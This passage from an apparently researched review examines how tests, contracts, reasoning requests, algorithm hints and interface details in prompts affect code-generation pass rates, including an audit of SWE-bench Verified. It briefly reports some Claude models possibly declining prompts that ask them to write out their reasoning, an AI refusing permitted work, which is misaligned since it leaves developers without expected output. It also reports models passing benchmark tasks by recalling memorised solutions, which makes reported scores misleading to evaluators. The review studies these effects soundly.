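|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3 | 41.2 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6 | 29.7 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5 | 29.1 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 39.5 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

With all the tests in the prompt, the pass rate at least doubled for every model. These programs were scored on the same tests the model had seen, so the last two columns cannot distinguish a better understanding of the task from code fitted to particular inputs. The column for half the tests is more informative because a program also had to pass the hidden tests and could not succeed just by returning the expected answers to the visible ones. Half the tests still produced between 60% and 64% of the full gain for every model.

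Much of that gain probably comes from visible tests supplying facts missing from the prompt. BigCodeBench's short descriptions leave out details that the tests check, and if a visible test expects a certain exception or column name, the hidden tests are likely to expect the same. Tests in a prompt therefore serve the same purpose as input-output examples, but more precisely. Across the 854 individual tests, including the full set of visible tests turned 213 to 230 failures into passes, depending on the model, but also turned 32 to 49 passes into failures.

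*Tests as Prompt* (2025) uses tests as the specification in 1,000 tasks, where the model receives the test code and must write a program that passes it. For a new function, someone must first write those tests, which requires all the same decisions as writing a prose specification.

### Contracts and formal notation

Preconditions and postconditions help when they add information. *A Study of Preconditions and Postconditions as Design Constraints*, a master's thesis (Newcomb, 2025), added them to prompts for whole classes in Python, Java and C++. They significantly raised the initial pass rates of six models, particularly in Python, and smaller or weaker models gained most. Newcomb's reason for the experiment was that ordinary descriptions are ambiguous, so these conditions can supply missing requirements.

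The gain is much smaller when the model derives the contract from a description it already has. In *Better Specifications, Better Code*, Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to turn programming-contest problems into contracts and then write code from both. They then trained each model to write better contracts, and finally had the trained model check and repair its own contracts. The same untrained model wrote the code every time. The table shows how many of 1,007 problems each model solved.

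| Model | No contract | Own contract | Contract after training | Trained, checked and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |

With its own contract, a model solved one to ten more problems, a gain of 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. Training and repair raised the total gain to between 1.5 and 3.3 points. Every step improved every model, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the gain from each step was small. For the final step, Gidey and colleagues report how many problems each model gained and lost. DeepSeek gained 32 and lost 20, which gives a McNemar statistic of 2.8. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B gained 25 and lost 14, which gives 3.1. None of the five models reaches the significance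 threshold of 3.84.

The experiment has no control in which the model reasons before coding but writes no contract, so the contract may help partly because writing it makes the model think about the problem. The experiment also cannot show which part of a contract matters. Qwen3.5-27B solved 208 problems with preconditions alone, 211 with postconditions alone, and 204 with invariants alone (conditions that must hold throughout the computation), compared with 213 with the complete contract.

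These contracts also pair each logical expression with an English description, so they do not isolate the effect of notation. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a test that changes the notation while keeping the content the same. It has 1,006 contest problems, each with a prose description and an expert-checked specification in Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. When the formal specification replaced the prose, accuracy fell for every model. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy also fell when it received both, from 95.4% with prose alone to 80.6%, or about 149 fewer problems solved.

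The second comparison is more informative because adding logic to the contest site's prose keeps the worked examples, which are lost when logic replaces the prose. The score still dropped by nearly 15 points. The extra text may have drawn the model towards Verus's own dialect and its proofs, and away from ordinary Rust. If so, the drop would be weak evidence about formal notation in a more familiar language.

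In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code together with a proof that it met them. Adding a natural-language description did not significantly improve the results. Repeating requirements in a second form seems to help little when the first already contains them.

No controlled trial covered here shows that formal notation beats plain prose with the same content, and the closest comparison favours prose. Software can check the finished program against a formal specification, but a prompt template gains from this only if the check is run.

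### When the specification is wrong, incomplete or ignored

One problem used by Gidey and colleagues asks for a quantity summed over every contiguous part of a sequence. The model's contract described this correctly in English, but the logical expression beside it computed the quantity only once. The code followed the expression and failed. The same model solved the problem when given a contract whose English description and logical expression agreed.

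Such errors are common. After training, checking and repair, human reviewers judged between 176 and 426 of each model's 1,007 contracts to be correct. Pass rates were 25% to 36% for problems with correct contracts and usually much lower for those with defective contracts. Gidey and colleagues caution that an easy problem makes both a correct contract and a correct program more likely, so the gap does not measure how much a defective contract lowers the pass rate.

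The automatic check missed 185 of Qwen3.5-27B's 481 defective contracts and flagged 211 of its 526 sound ones. Repair may even have broken some of the sound ones. The reviewers judged 526 contracts sound before this stage but only 426 correct afterwards, though they may have applied a different standard the second time. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) reports that none of 24 models could write correct preconditions and postconditions for every program in ten attempts. Some of the incorrect ones passed the human-written tests and failed only when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

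An incomplete specification is harder to notice because everything in it is true. If the contract for `split_bill` omitted the one-cent rule, a function that returned 1000, 0 and 0 would satisfy it. Even experts made this mistake in *VeriContest*. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, with −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions by running them on deliberately wrong answers. A developer could test the rules in a template the same way.

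A model may also ignore a rule that is correct and complete. In *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?*, Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) added the input rules of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ problems to the descriptions, for example, that a list must contain only integers. A second version of each prompt also included one rule-breaking input for each rule. They tested the generated programs on inputs that broke the rules. The table shows the results on HumanEval+.

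| Model | Rules enforced, prose only (%) | Rules enforced, prose and examples (%) | Pass@1, prose only (%) | Pass@1, prose and examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.9 | 91.0 | 84.4 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44.1 | 79.3 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.0 | 87.8 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 52.9 | 69.5 | 72.2 | 67.1 |

With prose alone, most models enforced fewer than half of the rules. Adding the examples greatly raised that share but lowered correctness on valid inputs by one to five points. On MBPP+, enforcement also rose for every model, while correctness fell for two of the four and barely changed for the others.

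Some of the unenforced rules were ambiguous rather than ignored. A sentence stating that the list contains only integers can be a promise by the caller, which the function need not check. The precondition of `split_bill` has the same ambiguity. An example input that must cause an error removes the ambiguity, so the examples clarified the rule as well as emphasizing it. If a program should reject invalid input, the template should include that requirement and name the exception to raise. The measured gain may overstate how well the programs handle other kinds of bad input, because the examples and the scoring inputs came from the same generator.

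Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that telling models not to use the tests in the prompt made almost no difference to pass rates, though it did lead Phi-4 and Ministral to write code closer to what they wrote without tests. Leaving text out of the prompt is the reliable way to keep a model from using it.

Longer lists of rules may make the problem worse. Dhuri cites work by Dente, Satriani and Papotti in which coding agents followed structural requirements less well as the requirements accumulated, and warns that a preamble much longer than seven rules may become less effective. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes prompt rules as enforcement by persuasion, because the model may ignore them. In four of the projects it followed, the first review found blocking problems in 15 of 20 artefacts. Where software can check a rule, as Dhuri's checkers did for floating-point money, running the check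 on every program will catch violations.

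## Requests to reason, plan or use an efficient algorithm, across model generations

Strategic guidance is about the method, unlike the specifications and tests in the paired trials. The factorial experiments tested only the simplest kind, a general request to think carefully, which had no significant effect on any model's pass rate. Other guidance is more specific, such as a required form for the model's plan or the name of a method. The value of guidance may also differ for reasoning models.

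### Three kinds of guidance for one function

Suppose the task is to write `count_divisors(n)`, which returns how many positive integers divide n. The obvious program tries every number from 1 to n. A faster one uses the fact that divisors come in pairs. If d divides n, so does n/d, and the smaller of the two is at most √n. For 36, the pairs are 1 and 36, 2 and 18, 3 and 12, 4 and 9, and 6 with itself, so a program that stops at 6 can still find all nine divisors.

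| Kind of guidance | Text added to the prompt | New information |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning request | Think carefully and explain your answer step by step. | None |
| Structured plan | First write the input and output with their types, then a rough solution made of sequences, branches and loops. Then write the code. | The form of the plan |
| Algorithm hint | Test candidates only up to the square root of n, and add two for each divisor you find. | A faster method |

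The first two texts suit any task, so a template can include them as fixed wording. The hint fits only this function, so it has to go in a slot, and whoever fills the slot must already know a good method and describe it correctly. A program that follows this hint literally returns 10 for 36, because it counts 6 twice. The plain program is slower but doesn't have this bug.

### Two early results

In a well-known early example of guidance changing a result, Döderlein, Khelladi and colleagues (2022), in *Piloting Copilot and Codex*, gave Copilot a HumanEval problem that asks for the largest even number between x and y, or −1 if there is none. Copilot returned the smallest even number. When they added "Write a quick algorithm to solve this problem." to the end of the prompt, its program was correct. When they then removed the input-output examples, it was wrong again.

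The added sentence doesn't mention even numbers, so it can't have supplied a missing fact. It may have steered Copilot towards a different familiar solution, but with only one program per prompt, the change could also be chance. Across many variations of the prompt and sampling settings, the researchers report a success rate of up to 79% for Codex, the model family behind Copilot, compared with 22% at the default settings. The best settings differed between problems, so no fixed template can be expected to achieve that gain.

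A year later, Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, tested plans written in the form of a program. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out reasoning steps before its answer, usually as a numbered list in ordinary language. Li and colleagues argued that such lists are ambiguous for code, since they often don't show where a loop begins and ends. They asked for a plan that starts with the input and output and uses only sequences, branches and loops. For `count_divisors`, it might look like this:

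```
Input: n: int
Output: count: int
1: Initialize count to 0
2: for each d from 1 to the square root of n:
3:     if d divides n:
4:         add 1 to count if d × d = n, otherwise add 2
5: return count
```

The method takes two model calls. In the first, the model receives three tasks with hand-written plans and writes a plan for the new task. In the second, it receives that plan, with a warning that the plan may contain errors, and writes the code. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval for the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023.

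| Prompt | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Problem alone | 49.7 |
| Three solved tasks | 52.5 |
| Three solved tasks with ordinary reasoning steps | 53.3 |
| Structured plan | 60.6 |
| Structured plan without sequences, branches and loops | 55.7 |
| Structured plan without the input and output | 59.7 |
| Pseudocode in place of the plan | 55.2 |

The paper's largest gain over ordinary chain-of-thought prompting was 7.35 percentage points, or about 12 of the 164 problems; the paper reports this as a relative improvement of 13.79%. The gains on two other benchmarks, in Python and C++, were 5.2 and 3.6 points. Using different worked plans, or having different people write them, hardly changed the result.

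Part of the gain may come from how the researchers sampled the programs. For the other prompts, they sampled fairly randomly. For the structured method, they sampled only the plan that way, and the model then wrote its most probable code for each plan, which tends to raise the chance that a single program passes. With five attempts per problem, the structured method's lead over ordinary reasoning steps shrank to 1.8 points. Sampling probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the pseudocode version seems to have used the same two calls and gained only 1.9 points.

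The input and output lines of the plan work like an interface constraint that the model writes for itself. In one example, where a function had to report whether a list contains duplicates, ChatGPT's function printed a message when the plan lacked these lines, but returned the right type when the plan specified a true-or-false output. The lines added only one point overall, perhaps because HumanEval's signatures and examples already supply most of that information.

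Later methods varied the form of the plan. According to the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), PlanSearch has the model extract a high-level plan from the problem before writing code, Modularization-of-Thought splits the problem into a graph of small reasoning steps, and CodeChain has the model revise its programs by reusing promising parts of earlier attempts. Methods that call the model several times per task should be compared with a plain prompt that also gets several attempts.

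### Rerunning the prompts on successive models

Rudyk and colleagues tested whether such techniques help less as models improve. They compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 195 of the CodePromptEval tasks, with three programs per prompt. They tested the plain prompt, the original reasoning request, the original input-output examples and two added techniques. One extends the reasoning request with an instruction to express all reasoning steps in code. The other combines the request and the examples with two wrong explanations, which software made by shuffling the names and numbers in a correct one.

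GPT-4o passed 42.3% of the time with the plain prompt, 43.6% with examples and 41.0% with the reasoning request. In the original experiment, it scored 47.7%, 51.6% and 47.2% on the same tasks. The lead of examples over the plain prompt fell from about eight tasks to two or three. The 41.0% for the reasoning request may be an error, because the paper's counts of passing programs give 41.5% for that prompt and 41.0% for reasoning in code.

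Those counts are easier to interpret than the percentages. The next table gives the average number of tasks solved out of 195 with the plain prompt, and the change with each addition.

| Model | Plain prompt | Reasoning request | Reasoning in code | Examples | Examples, right and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | −1.0 | −6.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | −1.7 | −2.7 | +2.3 | +7.7 |
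| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −2.3 | +0.3 | −4.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | −1.0 | −1.3 | +1.7 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +6.7 | +5.3 | +7.3 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | −3.0 | −3.3 | +9.3 | +9.7 |

The reasoning request lowered the score for five of the six models, by one to three tasks. It can hardly have become less useful in newer GPT models, because it didn't help GPT-3.5 either. In the GPT family, the result for examples fits the claim best. Their benefit fell from 8.3 tasks to 2.3, while the benefit of the last technique rose slightly. In the Mistral family, both reasoning techniques helped Mistral 7B but hurt Mistral Large. But Mistral Large has about 18 times as many parameters, and Rudyk and colleagues had to wrap the smaller model's prompts in special markers. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size and generation here.

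The paper's summary tables make the pattern look clearer than it is, because they subtract one relative change from another. The reasoning request hurt both Qwen models, but it hurt the newer one less, so the family gets a score of +1.9, which the paper describes as a marginal gain. The older Qwen model also solved four fewer tasks when given examples, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that Qwen models continue to benefit from them.

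Most of these changes could be due to chance. Qwen2.5 solved 69, 74 and 75 tasks in three runs of the same plain prompt. The standard error for one score is about seven tasks, although a comparison paired by task, such as McNemar's test on the public data, would be more precise. The technique with wrong explanations, which looks best on GPT-4o, also includes the examples. Compared with examples alone, it solved 5.3 more tasks on GPT-4o and 3.0 fewer on Mistral 7B, with the other four models in between.

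The experiment also omits the conditions most relevant to templates in use today. None of its prompts included a signature, the part that helped most in the original study. Its newest models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. It supports only the modest conclusion that a general request to reason did little for non-reasoning models of that period.

### Models trained to reason

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on HumanEval. They tested a chain of reasoning and several multi-agent methods. In AgentCoder, one agent writes tests, another writes the program, and a third runs the tests and returns the results for another attempt. LDB runs the program in small blocks and shows the model the variables' values after each one. They also ran each method without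 test feedback or extra rounds.

| Method | GPT-4o pass@1 (%) | o1-mini pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 90.4 | 93.9 |
| Chain of reasoning | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| AgentCoder | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| AgentCoder without feedback | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| LDB | 94.5 | 96.3 |
| LDB without feedback | 91.5 | 94.4 |

Prompting for a chain of reasoning helped GPT-4o solve about two more problems but had no significant effect on o1-mini. Running the code and feeding the results back helped both models. Without that feedback, AgentCoder did worse than a prompt containing only the problem, even though its prompts still divided the work between a test writer and a programmer.

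OpenAI blocked o1-mini from writing out a chain of thought, so Wang and colleagues inserted one written by GPT-4o. Their result shows that o1-mini gained nothing from a weaker model's reasoning, but it does not quite test a request to reason. HumanEval also left little room for improvement, since o1-mini failed only about ten problems without help.

A second task in the same paper, translating Python functions to Java, shows that clarifying the interface can help more than asking for reasoning. Without an example, GPT-4o scored 0% and o1-mini 8.5%. One example raised these scores to 77.6% and 80.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to format, because the models often wrote a whole class where the tests expected a single function. Asking the models to summarise the Python code first, a kind of reasoning step, raised GPT-4o's score to 66.0% but o1-mini's only to 9.9%.

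More recently, *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompting methods on HumanEval+ and 150 MBPP+ problems, using small open models. The study started with 11 models of 1 to 34 billion parameters but dropped three from the comparison because two often produced malformed output and one used far more tokens than the rest. The table averages the remaining eight, which include reasoning models.

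| Method | Average pass@1 (%) | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 61.8 | 878 |
| Chain of thought | 63.9 | 707 |
| Five chains of thought, most common answer kept | 65.8 | 3,530 |
| Reasoning, action and observation in a loop | 59.6 | 5,889 |
| Reasoning in code, with a syntax check | 59.3 | 1,858 |
| Subproblems solved one at a time | 57.9 | 5,006 |

Chain of thought raised scores by two points on average, or about three tasks per benchmark. Splitting the problem into subproblems used nearly six times as many tokens as the direct request and gave worse results. Short, self-contained functions may offer little to split, and every extra step is another chance for a small model to make a mistake. The five-chain method scored best, but it had five attempts at each problem.

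The direct request used more tokens than the chain-of-thought prompt, even though it doesn't ask for reasoning. Al Mamun and colleagues traced this to the software that formats the prompts. A direct request gives a reasoning model no separate place to reason, so it may put its reasoning in the answer, where it can get mixed up with the code. Some of chain of thought's advantage may therefore come from how the reply is formatted, as with o3-mini's replies in JSON and XML.

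Garg's more specific request, to reason about edge cases first, did much better, raising the pass rate on easy tasks by 36 points. A model told only to think step by step may just restate the obvious part of a problem, while a request about edge cases directs it to the inputs where programs often fail. The two results come from different models and tasks, so testing this explanation would require comparing both requests on the same ones.

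### What the laboratories now advise

Anthropic and OpenAI now treat the depth of reasoning mainly as a setting. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its current Claude models, thinking is always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and the developer chooses an effort level. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists effort levels from low to max, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol has an option to switch reasoning off. The guide's sample prompts cover initiative, conflicting instructions, writing style, delegation and testing, but none asks the model to reason step by step.

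Anthropic and OpenAI both advise against detailed instructions on how to think. Anthropic recommends a general phrase such as "think thoroughly" over a hand-written plan, because it finds that Claude's reasoning "frequently exceeds what a human would prescribe". In *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI calls requests to think step by step unnecessary and sometimes harmful. For the later GPT-5.5, it advises developers to describe the expected outcome and avoid step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters.

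The advice changes when reasoning is off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends encouraging the model to "think" or outline its steps if its reasoning effort is set to none. Anthropic suggests the same as a fallback for models with thinking turned off. A template used both with and without reasoning may therefore need to include the request only when reasoning is off.

Prompt wording has limited effect on how much the newest models reason. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, and recommends lowering the effort level instead. Some Claude models may also decline prompts that ask them to write out their reasoning, so a template with an old chain-of-thought instruction could produce a refusal where the calling software expects a program.

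The value of asking a model to check its work has also changed. Anthropic says that asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria reliably catches errors in code and mathematics. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work, so the instruction leads to excessive checking and wasted tokens. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as thorough in testing, and its sample prompt on testing includes an instruction to write fewer tests for small changes.

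Neither company publishes the measurements behind most of this advice. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* does report that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. That is good evidence that much of the old prompt had become unnecessary for those tests. But a system prompt contains much more than strategic guidance, so the result doesn't show which kinds of text were unnecessary. It also doesn't show whether the shorter prompt would work as well on tasks the evaluations leave out.

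Anthropic and OpenAI can test prompts on a scale that outside researchers can't match, so their agreement deserves weight. It also fits the published results, in which a general request to reason had little effect on GPT-4o in 2024. A factorial experiment on a current model, varying the request and the effort level, would show whether the request still has any effect.

### Algorithm hints and requests for fast code

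An algorithm hint is different because it can contain something the model has failed to work out. In HumanEval's problem 129, for example, the model must find the smallest path of k cells in a square grid that contains each number from 1 to N² once. Paths are compared number by number from the start and may revisit cells. In the grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, the answer for k = 3 is 1, 2, 1.

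Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's program searched through the possible paths and timed out. Each cell has up to four neighbours, so the number of paths from one cell can quadruple at each step, reaching as many as 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, for k = 15. GPT-4o's programs still timed out under two multi-agent methods, including LDB, which feeds back results from running the code. o1-mini solved the problem with dynamic programming, which stores the results of subproblems and reuses them.

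The problem does not require a search. No cell holds a number smaller than 1, so the smallest path starts at 1, moves to its smallest neighbour, and alternates between the two until it has k cells. A hint explaining this would probably let a much weaker model solve the problem, whereas a request to think leaves the model to discover it. Anyone who can write that hint has already solved the hard part, so hints are most useful to developers who know the method and want the model to write the code.

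Requests for efficiency are a middle case because they state a goal but leave the method to the model. There is little evidence on them. The "quick algorithm" sentence in the Copilot experiment changed whether one program was correct, but Döderlein and colleagues don't give that program's running time. Al Mamun and colleagues cite earlier work in which generated code did not consistently save energy unless the prompt explicitly guided the model towards efficient implementations. That suggests efficiency requests can have some effect, but it doesn't show how large the gain is or how many programs break as a result.

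Ordinary pass rates can't settle the question either. A test checks only whether a program returns the correct answer within the time limit, so a program that runs a thousand times faster may get the same score. If Python performs ten million simple loop steps a second, then for n = 10⁹ the plain `count_divisors` takes 100 seconds and the square-root version takes about 0.003 seconds. But if the largest test input is 1,000, both finish almost instantly.

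Stating the size of the input may work better than asking for fast code. For example, "n may be as large as 10¹²" describes how other code will call the function, and it rules out a slow program without prescribing a replacement. This matches OpenAI's advice to describe the outcome. But a stated limit may sometimes lead a model to take an unsafe shortcut, as Akli and colleagues suspected in the road-network problem.

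A trial of efficiency requests would have to measure speed and correctness separately. For `count_divisors`, it could compare the plain prompt with a request for fast code, a stated input size and the square-root hint. Large inputs would show which programs are fast, and perfect squares such as 36 would expose programs that count the square root twice.

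## Benchmarks and contests in which programs must fit a fixed interface

A fast, correct algorithm is useless if the calling program cannot find the function or read its output. Benchmark tests call each program in one exact way, so a program with a different interface fails. In contests between programs, a game server enforces the interface.

### One function, seven ways to fail the same test

Suppose a test file imports `split_bill`, which divides a bill into shares of whole cents, and checks that `split_bill(1000, 3) == [334, 333, 333]`, but the prompt contained only a sentence about sharing a bill fairly. Each program in the table gets the arithmetic right.

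| What the program does differently | What the test run shows |
|---|---|
| Names the function `divide_bill` | ImportError |
| Puts the function inside a class, as LeetCode requires | ImportError |
| Takes the number of people first and the total second | AssertionError, because it splits 3 cents among 1,000 people |
| Returns the tuple (334, 333, 333) | AssertionError, because Python never treats a tuple and a list as equal |
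| Prints the shares and returns nothing | AssertionError |
| Reads the total from standard input | An input error while the file loads |
| Begins with "Here is the function:" | SyntaxError |

Some differences from the expected interface are harmless. A list of decimals such as 334.0 passes a test that expects integers, because Python treats 334.0 and 334 as equal. Parameter names matter only if the test passes arguments by name, as in `split_bill(total=1000, people=3)`.

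Three of the seven programs stop with an AssertionError, so a researcher who sorts failures by error type would count these interface mismatches as logic errors.

A function signature such as `def split_bill(total: int, people: int) -> list[int]` specifies the function's name, argument order and return type, which helps explain the gains Khojah and colleagues measured when they added signatures. It doesn't specify whether the total is in cents or dollars, and it can't stop a model from adding text around the code. Wrapping the code in JSON or XML can help with the extra text but may introduce formatting errors.

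### What benchmark prompts include

HumanEval and MBPP prompts show each function's name and arguments. Later benchmarks differ widely in how much of the interface they include.

| Benchmark | Interface information in the prompt |
|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, completion version | Imports, signature and a detailed docstring with examples |
| BigCodeBench, instruction version | A shorter request in prose, followed by the imports and signature |
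| SWE-bench Verified | The text of a GitHub issue, plus the project's existing code |
| SWE-bench Pro | A problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of the interface |

Both versions of BigCodeBench include the function signature, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the signature helps. Models generally score lower on the instruction version because it omits details found in the other version's longer docstring, such as examples. Measuring the signature's effect would require a version with only prose.

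SWE-bench, released in 2023, was built from solved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests must change from failing to passing, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, to remove those with vague issues or overly specific tests. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

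### Tests that import a name nobody mentioned

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many such problems remained. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 problems, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix does not need. In 26, they checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous faults. Because the audit covered only hard problems, 59.4% is not an estimate of the fault rate for the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of it.

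One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a project that includes a tool for drawing diagrams of Python classes. According to the issue, the tool ignores type hints, and a parameter declared as a string should appear as one in the diagram. The developer who fixed it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports at the top. A model could fix the diagrams without defining a function of that name, but Python would then stop at the import and run none of the file's tests.

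In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, developers fixed three separate issues with one function in a single change, and the tests cover all three. The benchmark's description covers only one, so a model that solves the problem described can still fail.

In the Pylint case, no existing code called the helper. The developer chose its name freely while writing the fix, and the test then required every solution to use that name. Benchmarks built from past changes are prone to this flaw because people who already knew the solution wrote their tests.

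### When a model remembers the missing name

A model can pass such a test if it saw the solution in training. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release history in its reasoning and added it.

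OpenAI then checked how common such recall was. It gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each problem, and 15 turns to elicit those details from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identifier. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed the published cases by hand.

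OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve SWE-bench Verified problems they had seen before, because they remembered details, such as the required interface, that the descriptions left out. On 23 February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI, an independent research group, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* results page but still reports scores on 484 of the tasks.

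Scores kept rising, and *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the leading system had reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026. That leaves 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers judged flawed. The flaws did not make all of these problems impossible, since o3 had solved some of them on some attempts, and stronger models may also be better at guessing a project's naming habits. But `get_annotation` is not the only sensible name, so even a skilled model could choose another, and recall is the most likely explanation for many of the 67 passes.

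### What SWE-bench Pro adds

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which OpenAI recommended instead, addresses the problem through its prompts. People added a list of requirements and an interface description to each problem statement, so that the agent knows about any specific functions, signatures or behaviour that the tests check.

The paper also reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both did significantly worse when they received only the problem statement, without these additions. It explains that agents then produce more varied solutions, especially for new features, while the tests accept only a narrow set.

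The trial is direct evidence that interface and requirement text raises measured pass rates for coding agents as well as for models writing single functions. It removed both kinds of text together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that the agents wrote worse code without them, because some of the rejected solutions would have satisfied the person who reported the issue.

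OpenAI's probe also found some leaked solutions in SWE-bench Pro, though they were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Functions that change between library releases

A generated program must also fit the interfaces of the libraries it calls, which can change between versions. Version 2.0 of pandas, a popular Python library for tables of data, removed the method `DataFrame.append`, which many older scripts use. A model trained on those scripts may write code that works in version 1 but stops with an AttributeError in version 2. In CodePromptEval, a list of package names sometimes failed to prevent invented imports, and package names alone also don't specify which version to use.

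Adding "pandas 2.2" to a prompt specifies the release to write for, but this helps only if the model has learned what changed in that release. That knowledge can be uncertain. In its reasoning about Django, GPT-5.2 dated the arrival of `edit_only` to "around 4.1 or 4.2" before choosing to add the parameter. OpenAI confirms that 4.1 was right. If the project had used 4.1 and the model had relied on the version number alone, dating the parameter to 4.2 would have led it to leave out something the tests needed.

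Putting the installed function's signature in the prompt avoids this dependence on memory, and so does running the program and returning the error to the model. Dhuri's preamble named the Python version, but always alongside its other rules, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the version line. A direct test would run the same tasks against two releases of a library and include the version number in half of the prompts.

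### One template for nine games

In a contest, a program has to fit the interface and then beat other programs that fit it too. *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026) builds such a contest around a single prompt template. The template first states the objective, which is to write a player that can win against varied opponents. It then gives the rules of the game and examples of the data format. The third part fixes the code structure, including the imports and the required methods, and the last part encourages creative algorithms, game-theoretic reasoning, efficiency and documentation.

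Every program must define a method called `select_action`, which receives the state of the game and a list of true or false values showing whether each possible move is legal. It returns the number of the chosen move. In Connect Four, the seven moves, one per column, are numbered from 0. A program that counted from 1 would drop each piece one column too far to the right, even if it followed the rest of the template.

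Eighteen models wrote programs for nine games, including Sudoku, Reversi and poker. Software tested each program for structure, basic function, game logic and robustness, and returned any errors to the model for up to three rounds of repair. The programs then played each other. The researchers ran the whole process five times, so each model wrote 45 programs.

| Model | Programs that entered play, out of 45 | Errors and timeouts during play | Matches won |
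|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 0.14% | 39.6% |
| o3-mini | 45 | 0.14% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 0.07% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45 | 0.21% | 21.0% |
| Mercury-Coder | 35 | 0.16% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 34 | 0.98% | 13.4% |

Across 18 models, 59 of the 810 programs (7%) never entered play. Those that did rarely produced errors, and no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%. Most of the difference between models therefore came from how well the programs played. Six models got all 45 of their programs into play, and their win rates ranged from 21.0% to 38.8%. Mercury-Coder's programs passed every structure test but only 67% of the logic tests.

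Ordinary tests seem to be a fair guide to contest results, although Peng and colleagues conclude that they predict them poorly, citing a correlation of 0.23 between models' test pass rates and their competitive ranking. The correlation between pass rate and average rank over the nine games, calculated from their tables, is about 0.6. They also describe o3-mini, which had the best pass rate, as mid-tier in the tournament, but it has the second-best average rank and the second-highest win rate. There are large exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1, which came 15th on tests and won the most matches.

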